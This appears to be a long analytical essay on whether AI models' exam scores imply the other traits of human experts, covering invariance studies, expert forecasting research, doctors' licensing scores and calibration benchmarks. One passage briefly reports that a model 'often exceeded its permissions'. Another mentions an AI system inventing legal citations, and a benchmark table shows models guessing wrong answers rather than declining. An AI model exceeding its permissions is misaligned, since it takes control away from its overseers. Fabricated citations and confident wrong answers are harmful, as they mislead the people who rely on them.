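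Some open problems may also be easier than they look. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Bloom had made a similar criticism of earlier AI successes, many of which involved obscure problems and well-known techniques. He exempts a few, including the unit distance result, and he and Adamczewski call these a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

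First Proof comes closest to a fair test of the step from exam to research, because it used a released model, fixed the problems in advance and allowed no human input. Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on it, solved nine for $1,888. This clearly supports the prediction that a model with Astra's exam scores could do a substantial part of a research mathematician's work. But the reviewers found the writing generally weak, even in ProofCouncil's solutions. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist made the same complaint about another OpenAI proof, finding its central idea deep in the paper with nothing to mark it as important. The specialist gained no understanding of the result from its Lean proof.

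### Fields without a proof checker

A success rate of 9% is a triumph in mathematics because failed attempts do little harm. Suppose a system solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

With a proof checker, people can throw away the failures and keep the correct proof, so the system delivers a solution 96% of the time. Without any way of telling good attempts from bad ones, someone who picks one of the 30 at random will be right only 10% of the time. (Real attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the gain from repetition is usually smaller.)

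Most professions have no such checker. A hospital cannot try 30 treatment plans on one patient and keep the one that worked, and a client may not discover for years that a contract is flawed. Someone, usually an expert, has to judge the work before anyone relies on it. Even in mathematics, First Proof needed thirty specialists, meeting over two days, to grade solutions written in ordinary language. When checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it, the value of an AI system depends on how often its first answer is right and whether it warns people when it may be wrong.

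Results from ordinary office work are less impressive than benchmark results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led an October round of Epoch's tests on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, with an average of 65%. They say benchmark results can look better than this because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself.

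Defenders of the modest claim can reasonably reply that 65% is a high score for work of this kind, and that when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. The two tests used different tasks, so the improvement is hard to measure. For an employer in a field like this, high exam scores are a good reason to try a model, but the employer still has to check whether its work is good enough to use.

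## The case that human co-occurrence does not carry over to machines

Because the doctor who treated the tired man learned to follow up her patients in the same years she learned about anaemia, her exam results are evidence of both. A language model that gives the same answers has never worked on a ward, so critics argue that its score is much weaker evidence of the other traits.

### Two routes to the same score

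In people, years of supervised practice, feedback and selection lead to the knowledge that produces high exam scores, and also to reliability, careful checking and persistence. An employer who sees a high score infers that this training probably produced it, and from the training infers the other traits. This inference works even if knowing the answers does nothing to make a person careful.

In the diagram for a language model, the cause at the top is training, first on an enormous amount of text and then with developers rewarding good answers. An arrow runs from this training to the exam score. Arrows may also run to the other traits, but the human diagram gives no reason to draw them, because the practice and selection that justified them for people are missing.

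Some arrows belong in both diagrams, because knowledge helps directly with other parts of expert work. The argument therefore removes only part of the inference. In the earlier example of law graduates, exam scores correlated at 0.5 with skill at finding errors, so a score two standard deviations above average raised the expected skill by one. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 comes from the direct help that knowledge gives, and 0.3 from the training that produced both. If someone gained the knowledge without the training, the score would raise the estimate by only

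0.2 × 2 = 0.4

standard deviations. The split is invented, and knowledge may help a model more or less than it helps a person.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made an early version of this argument in 2023, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 partly on questions from its training data, but they were more concerned that language models solve problems differently from people. VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* explained that models often acquire and use knowledge differently, too. Narayanan and Kapoor called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots" in their subtitle. That now looks too strong, at least in mathematics, where the models with the best exam scores went on to solve research problems.

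An older test of common sense shows how a machine can reach correct answers by a different route than people do. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes a pair of sentences from the test in which a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. The last word decides whether "it" means the tree or the roof. Researchers assumed that answering required some knowledge of the world, but the sentences turned out to contain statistical clues. People write about removing trees and repairing roofs more often than the reverse, so a system could get both right from word associations alone.

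Models have also been uneven in abilities that usually go together in people. GPT-4 did much better on the bar exam as a whole than on its written half, which Martínez says is closer to what lawyers do every day in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. In another early test, models outscored chemists in every topic but could not judge their own performance accurately, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. Those models are long out of date, and later ones may have closed both gaps, but neither gap was visible in the exam totals.

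### When equal scores mean different things

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues make a more technical version of the argument in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests...* (2026). To build a test, psychologists try out questions on a sample of the people they want to measure, drop the questions that work badly and use the answers to estimate how each remaining question relates to the trait being measured. The results hold for that population. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody would give the SAT, an American college admission test, to young children, and that language models are even further outside the population it was designed for. They call this problem population mismatch.

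The trait may also take a different form in the new group, or not exist there, which they call construct mismatch. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show zero, but nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Legal ability is a less clear-cut case, since models do solve legal problems. But the term "legal ability" is useful for lawyers partly because those who can recall the rules can usually apply them to a messy set of facts. In a model these might be two separate abilities, and a single score would not distinguish them.

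A model may also score well because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* compares this to a candidate seeing the paper the night before. Examiners disqualify that candidate, however high the mark, because the mark no longer supports the conclusions usually drawn from it. Contamination can't explain how models solved open mathematical problems, whose answers nobody had written down. But it is still a concern for professional exams, which tend to reuse the same kinds of question.

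A small invented example shows how equal scores can hide unequal ability. An exam has 100 questions, and the examiners want to know how well candidates solve problems they have not met before. A human candidate recognises 20 of the questions from revision and answers them from memory, while a model recognises 60. Both score 80:

person: 20 + 80 × 0.75 = 80

model: 60 + 40 × 0.50 = 80

The person solved three quarters of the problems that were new to them, and the model solved half of those that were new to it. On an exam made up entirely of problems new to both, the expected scores would be 75 for the person and 50 for the model.

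This exam lacks measurement invariance, which requires equally skilled people and models to have the same chance of getting any particular score. A model as good as the person at new problems would have scored 60 + 40 × 0.75 = 90 instead of 80. The groups differ both in the points they get without the skill (20 for people and 60 for models) and in the points the skill can add (80 and 40). Full invariance requires both numbers to match. A weaker form requires only the second to match, so that the same improvement in skill raises the score equally in both groups.

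Sühr and colleagues compared people's answers on a personality test with those from 100 runs of GPT-4. One question asked how well the phrase "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" described the respondent. Open-mindedness, the trait behind the question, explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether 100 runs of one model can stand in for a population, and they had to leave out 18 questions because GPT-4's answer to each was the same in every run.

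Even if an exam passed the invariance test, a model's score would not show that it has the other traits that accompany knowledge in human experts. An exam could measure chemical knowledge equally well in students and models, yet that knowledge might be correlated with careful checking only in students, much as shoe size is correlated with reading ability only among children. Inferring expertise from a model's score requires that the exam measure the same thing in models as in people, and that the traits be linked in the same way.

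Sühr and colleagues warn that bar exam results encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. People who know enough law to pass the bar exam rarely invent cases, so a lawyer used to human colleagues might not think to check. The episode doesn't show that the lawyers trusted the system because of exam scores.

### A chemistry test for students and chatbots

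In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel examined invariance on tests of ability, one question at a time. They used a 22-question high school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question quantitative part of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each test 20 times.

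The chemistry totals were close. Averaged over all the questions, the students got 71% right and the chatbots 76%. On single questions the two groups were often far apart:

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in a reaction | 48% | 98% |
| Changes in a solution's concentration over several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Symbols matched to pictures of particles in a solution | 97% | 67% |
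| Gas volumes measured under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

Zeinfeld and colleagues then compared students and chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the test. If the two groups still differ on a question, the question works differently for them. Their preferred method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions, four in the chatbots' favour and six in the students', and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions. To see how often the method wrongly flagged questions, they put randomly chosen people in the chatbots' place and repeated the analysis 50 times. It flagged none on the entrance exam. In chemistry it was mostly stable, though one of the ten flagged questions proved unreliable.

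Two chemistry specialists looked for patterns in the flagged questions. The chatbots did well where a common misconception misleads students, such as the belief that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions. They did badly on diagrams that left something out and on wording that students had to interpret. In the question on gas volumes, for example, students had to realise that "under the same conditions" meant the volumes were proportional to the amounts of gas.

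A teacher who knows that a student got 76% can make a fair guess at which questions the student missed, but would often guess wrong about a chatbot with the same mark. This is a problem even when an exam is used only to sample knowledge, and not to assess reliability or judgement.

The study has several weaknesses. Its 120 sets of chatbot answers came from only six systems, three of them older versions that did much worse than the rest. The newer ones may have been trained on some of the questions. Stronger models have since replaced all six, and some of the gaps, especially in reading diagrams, may be smaller now.

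### Personality tests as a parallel

Much of the work on invariance has used personality questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Such questionnaires include opposing statements about the same trait. An anxious person will tend to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who likes to agree, whatever the statement, will say yes to both.

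Among the people, agreement with the worried statements and agreement with the calm ones correlated at −0.82, as one would expect if the answers reflected how anxious they were. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. Meyer and colleagues turn this correlation into an estimate of how much of the difference between respondents comes from the habit of answering towards one end of the scale, whatever the statement:

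share due to habit = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

That gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the questionnaire's five personality traits, the share was 9 to 16% in people and 81 to 90% in models. Larger models had only slightly less of this bias. The ten commercial models in the study did better than the freely downloadable ones, but still did worse than people on most traits.

The bias can produce normal-looking scores. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", which counts as 4 out of 5, to every statement. Psychologists reverse the scale for statements that describe the opposite trait. If half of the statements are reversed, half of the model's 4s become 2s and its average is 3, close to an ordinary person's. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that the model had an ordinary personality.

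Other results are more mixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for people in surveys, found that models' answers about work performance grouped together much as people's did. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, ten models seemed to match the human pattern fairly well, but the match was no better than chance. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in other tasks, and concluded that the scores were not a valid guide to that behaviour.

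These findings need not extend to exams. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so a habit of agreeing can produce almost any profile. On a four-option exam, a model that always chose the same letter would get about 25%, so this bias cannot explain a score of 90%. Many personality items also presuppose a body and a social life ("I like to go to parties"), unlike chemistry questions. And a model that solves a chemistry problem is doing what the exam tests, whereas a questionnaire mostly collects descriptions of behaviour elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and attitudes to risk, and leave open whether their results hold in other domains. The parallel supports the narrower point that a score can look normal when something quite different produced it.

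### Replies

A model's training text records a great deal of expert practice, including case reports, code reviews, corrections to published papers and long arguments about what went wrong. Defenders of exam scores can answer that the model has therefore had a kind of apprenticeship, because it may have to pick up some of the habits behind such text to predict it well. There is evidence that text at least carries information about which human traits go together. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave 14 models real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations among the people's own answers and exaggerated them. But a system can predict that conscientious people check their work and still fail to check its own. Much of a trainee's education, such as the drafts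 a supervisor sent back, also goes unrecorded.

Training after the text stage may give models traits that they don't get from text. Developers increasingly give models long tasks and reward success, which is closer to practice with feedback than reading is. GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its permissions, but GPT-6 Astra has a record of staying within them, which suggests that a trait missing from one model can appear in the next. If developers who train for high exam scores usually train for the other traits too, their training would be a common cause of both, and scores would again be a sign of the other traits. The strength of that sign would depend on what each company chose to train, and could change with the next release. Medical training also changes, but more slowly, and licensing bodies hold hospitals to similar standards. Only measurements across many models can show whether exam scores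 and the other traits are linked in this way.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, since rankings often carry over to new questions. They add that rankings are stable only among systems trained on the same data, and people and language models learn from very different material. A model that outscores experts on one exam may therefore score below them on a similar one, even if its rank among other models stays the same.

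The most important reply is that a failed invariance test may not prove that models lack the trait being tested. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared three models with people on two personality questionnaires and suggested that the traits might not exist in models. Meyer and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion too early, because the questionnaires may suit models badly. Testing invariance in models is also difficult because the population of models changes much faster than any human population, which makes it hard to find stable patterns to compare (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

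Researchers using better methods have sometimes found what a questionnaire missed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers inferred models' values from their free-form writing and found that the values related to one another largely as psychologists' theory of human values predicts. In another study, models chose what to do in detailed scenarios, and their choices showed sensible links between personality traits that abstract questions had not revealed.

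The same caution applies to exams. A chatbot's total understates its knowledge of chemistry if it misses a question because it misreads the diagram, and overstates its ability to solve new problems if it answers a question from memory. The common-cause argument shows that the ratio of pass rates in the earlier odds formula cannot be taken from human data. It does not show that the ratio for machines is 1, a value that would make the score worthless as evidence of the trait.

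## The case that the traits are loosely linked even in people

Psychologists who measured professionals at work have often found that they have some of the competences expected of experts but lack others. Both sides so far have assumed that human experts have them all, and have argued about whether machines do too. Highly trained people may know a field thoroughly and still predict badly in it, feel far too sure of their predictions, or judge the same case differently on different days. If this is common, an exam was never as good a sign of expertise as employers and clients suppose, and critics who compare AI systems with an ideal professional are using a standard that few people meet.

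### Political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking political experts to predict events. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts their number at 284, from politics, universities, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience in their field, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election.

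Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, which here means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. Someone who always gives each of the three outcomes a 33% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them happens, but shows no ability to tell which.

The experts barely beat this strategy. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner add that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same. (They count about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios counts more than 82,000, probably because each question produced three probabilities.) In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about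 70% of the time. The experts did no better in their own fields than in others.

The thinking style of Tetlock's experts made more difference to their forecasts than their credentials did. He called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained everything through one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. Foxes forecast better, and when events surprised them, they changed their minds about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

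Knowledge helped a little. The experts forecast better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Tetlock also considers political experts very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures. The same people therefore had two traits from the bundle, knowledge and problem formulation, but were poorly calibrated.

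### Knowing a lot and predicting badly

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts can know so much and predict so badly. They reviewed research on predictions such as which criminals will reoffend. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), simple statistical formulas quite often predicted more accurately than experts. In some fields, training improved predictions but later experience did not. Full-time radiologists, for instance, were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs.

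Camerer and Johnson's explanation was that experts often rely on rules that combine a few facts with crude cut-offs. An admissions officer might consider only applicants with an average grade above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. This rule excludes someone with a grade of 2.9 and a nearly perfect test score, whereas a formula would let the high score make up for the grade. But such rules are easy to apply and easy to build a story around. Experts can also use them to explain almost any past case, since six facts about an applicant give 15 pairs to base a rule on.

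Experts can also have the relevant knowledge but lose accuracy by applying it inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician by estimating how much weight that person gave to each part of the test. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' own knowledge the same way every time.

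Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the humans in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Even the formulas were often wrong. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people do worse than formulas mainly where the clues are weak, and they deny that such results prove experts incompetent.

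### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The two psychologists had started from opposite positions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuitions were often right, such as commanders at fires. To their surprise, they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to offer clues that reliably go with particular outcomes.
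- The person must have had a chance to learn those clues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were using a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Someone who predicts share prices fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

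Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, made knowledge only one of five components of competence and stressed the kind of task an expert faces. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of occupations:

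| Performance of experienced professionals | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
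| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Psychiatrists and court judges have usually passed much harder exams than livestock judges, so exams can't explain who is on which list. Differences in the work explain the lists better. A grain inspector sees thousands of similar samples and can check the results, while a judge who decides bail learns little about what the people kept in jail would have done if released.

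Kahneman and Klein suspect that most professionals have what they call "fractionated expertise", meaning that they are skilled at some tasks in their job and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Professionals often cannot tell where their skill ends. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

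Kahneman and Klein think that nobody can make accurate long-term political forecasts, so the poor record of Tetlock's experts does not show that they lacked a skill other people have. But an expert who cannot predict an event can still say so, and when Tetlock's experts were 90% sure that something would happen, it failed to happen three times in ten.

### Weather forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasters have one of the best records of any profession for estimating probabilities. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, according to research cited by Larrick and Feiler (2015) in *Expertise in Decision Making*. When doctors put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, only about 15% of the patients had it, according to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*.

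Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, report that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia but took account of how strongly each symptom indicated it. The doctors might therefore have earned full marks on an exam question asking which of two patients was more likely to have pneumonia.

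Larrick and Feiler attribute such differences partly to feedback. A forecaster makes a prediction every day and finds out within 24 hours whether it rained. An emergency doctor sees the immediate result of a treatment but often not the later ones, and the patients who come back are not typical of those treated. Missing a case of pneumonia is also usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a doctor who says 90% may partly mean that the patient needs an X-ray. Finally, results for one disease at one clinic are too little to show that doctors are badly calibrated in general, because skill can vary by task, as forecasters' skill does between rain and hail.

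### What exam scores predict about doctors

Some of the best evidence that exams do predict practice also comes from medicine. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 1,744 doctors on the three-part American licensing exam to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, and 2.7% of them died in hospital. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjustment for the patient's age and illnesses and several features of the doctor and hospital.

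For an average patient, this is the difference between roughly 27 and 25 deaths per 1,000. If better knowledge caused the difference, raising every doctor's score by one standard deviation would have prevented about 240 of the 4,021 deaths. The study cannot establish cause, because doctors with high scores may work in hospitals with more staff or specialists, which Abulela and colleagues could not measure. Most of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam.

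The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between a doctor's score and the doctor's effect on mortality. Before the adjustments, doctors differed in the logarithm of their patients' odds of death with a variance of 0.19, and one standard deviation of exam score went with a change of 0.07. Dividing the change by the standard deviation of the doctors' effects gives

0.07 ÷ √0.19 ≈ 0.16

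This correlation is well below the 0.5 in the earlier example of law graduates. A score two standard deviations above average would raise a doctor's expected success at keeping these patients alive by only about a third of a standard deviation.

Exam results also predict some kinds of misconduct or poor practice. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks in British specialist exams to later sanctions. It also describes an earlier American study in which foreign-trained doctors with lower licensing scores had higher patient mortality a decade later. Evidence on board certification, a further qualification for American specialists, is mixed. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* cites a study of 101,251 heart attack patients in which certified doctors more often met standards of care, such as giving aspirin, but their patients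 were no more likely to survive. In another study, certified doctors' patients survived more often.

Exam scores are less closely linked to traits further from medical knowledge. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, reports that licensing scores predicted later exam scores in family medicine but did not correlate with ratings of trainees on the competences expected of them. Among doctors training as blood and cancer specialists, the scores predicted neither awards nor publications. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that supervisors' ratings of trainees' professionalism and communication predicted how patients rated the same doctors in their first year of independent practice. Whether such ratings also predict patients' health is less clear.

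### Restricted range

These studies probably understate how well exams predict doctors' performance, because researchers can follow only the people who passed. Abulela and colleagues point out that doctors who failed the licensing exam never treated patients on their own, so nobody knows how their patients would have fared. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. Doctors who passed differ less in their exam scores than everyone who took the exam, while everything else that makes one doctor better than another still varies.

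Suppose that exam scores correlate at 0.5 with some skill among all candidates, and that only the top half pass. The spread of scores among those who pass is then about 0.6 of the original spread. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among those who pass is approximately

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.6²) ≈ 0.33

If only the top fifth pass, the correlation falls to about 0.26. The exam is just as informative about the original candidates in both cases, but a researcher who sees only those who passed would think it much less useful.

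Restricted range also weakens the argument that the traits are loosely linked in people. Every doctor in the Pennsylvania study had learned to examine patients, order tests and hand over a case to a colleague, because medical training requires it. A skill that everyone in a group has to about the same degree cannot correlate with anything inside that group, even if it is rare outside. Weak correlations among doctors therefore show that an exam is poor at picking out the best doctors, but not that patients are wrong to expect a minimum of practical skill from anyone with a licence. That minimum is much of what people rely on when they call someone an expert.

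### Measured experts as the standard

If the traits correlate only moderately in people, a high score never justified inferring that even a human candidate had all of them. This doesn't strengthen the case for an AI system with the same score, because evidence about its other traits would still be missing.

But when researchers test those traits, they should compare the system with what experts actually do. A model that is right 80% of the time when it is 90% confident is less well calibrated than a perfect expert or weather forecasters, but better calibrated than Tetlock's political experts and far better than the doctors who overestimated pneumonia. The fairest comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work, on the same cases and with the same information. Researchers cannot rely on reputation to choose those people. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they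 and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts agreed about who would do best, but their rankings predicted the results poorly.

However, beating experts' measured performance is not always a sign of expertise. The rule of predicting more of the same did slightly better than Tetlock's average expert, although it contains no knowledge of politics and could not generate a question about it. Outperforming experts on tasks that people do badly can show that a system is more useful than an expert, but not that it has an expert's abilities. Researchers need tasks at which good practitioners reliably succeed to show that.

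## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

Many human experts misjudge how often they are right, so an AI system could match or even beat them at knowing when it is likely to be wrong. This ability matters most in professions where no software can check the answers, as a proof checker can in mathematics. A system that answers 80% of a lawyer's questions correctly saves her little work if she has to check every answer, but a lot if it flags the doubtful ones. An ordinary exam cannot show whether a system does this, because a confident wrong answer, a hesitant wrong answer and a blank all score zero.

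### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Models, like political forecasters, can be good at calibration but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. A model that answers questions discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Abstention means declining to answer, ideally when the answer would probably be wrong.

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence, say all those between 80% and 90%. They compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps:

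expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

The Brier score needs no groups. It compares the confidence in each answer with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better on both measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error is 0. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

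Now suppose the model states 100% confidence in the six right answers and 90% in the four wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, and a user who noticed the pattern could ignore every answer below 95%. But its calibration is very poor, because none of the answers given 90% confidence is right. The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.4 × 0.9² ≈ 0.32.

A model could also assign 100% confidence to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones, scoring perfectly on both measures, and still give all ten answers. Users who saw only the answers would not benefit from its confidence scores. A model can abstain often but on the wrong questions. If it declines five of the ten questions at random, it will typically give three right answers and two wrong ones, so 60% of its answers are still right.

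One advantage of the Brier score is that a model gets the best expected result when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the model's expected score is 0.21 with a stated confidence of 70%, and a worse 0.30 with a stated confidence of 100%.

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in a particular answer from confidence that the model can solve the question. If a model solves a question in 60% of its tries, the ideal forecast for its next try is 60%. Once it has answered, the ideal confidence in that answer is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. The forecast helps in deciding whether to give the model a question, but anyone judging an answer it has already given needs the confidence in that answer.

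### Why ordinary exams reward guessing

Most exams for AI systems give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise a score. Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. If one leaves the other 40 blank, it scores 60. If the other guesses and gets ten of them right by luck, it scores 70 and ranks higher, despite giving 30 wrong answers.

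Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) applies it to four benchmarks that have long dominated language model rankings and finds that none gives any credit for declining to answer. Ravikumar also cites an estimate that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, have a wrong official answer. A model that sensibly declines one of these questions scores no better than one whose answer is marked wrong.

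The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The examiners choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points for answering and 0 for declining, so answering pays only when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, at 60% it loses 0.6 points, and a blind guess among four options loses 2. The guesser in the example would now score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the model that declined would keep its 60 points.

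The right threshold depends on the work. Someone looking for ideas may want every guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose might set t at 0.99, so that one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software.

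Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a threshold of t = 0.5. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

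hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is a guessing rate, which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it could have said that it did not know.

Developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers, and the firm tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at "max" and Google's at "high". For Gemini 4 Argon, high is the top setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and the others from October:

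| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | Above 65% | Under 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | About 65% | About 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | About 59% | About 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | At most about 48% | 2 or 3 |

The accuracy figures follow from the firm's other results. Carbon's net score is 54, so if a is its accuracy,

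a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, which gives a = 0.65 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.59

The same calculation gives about 65% for Opus 5.5, which had a net score of 48. Argon's net score was below 46, the third-best score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, so it was higher than Opus 5.5's.

The two Google models know less than the other two but are much less likely to mislead. More than nine in ten of the answers Carbon gave were right, compared with about eight in ten for Opus 5.5. On 100 questions, Opus 5.5 would give about six more right answers than Carbon and about 12 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. At a threshold of 0.75, where each wrong answer costs three points, Carbon would score about 44 and Opus 5.5 about 14. (Nobody told the models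 about that penalty, and they might have guessed less if they had known.)

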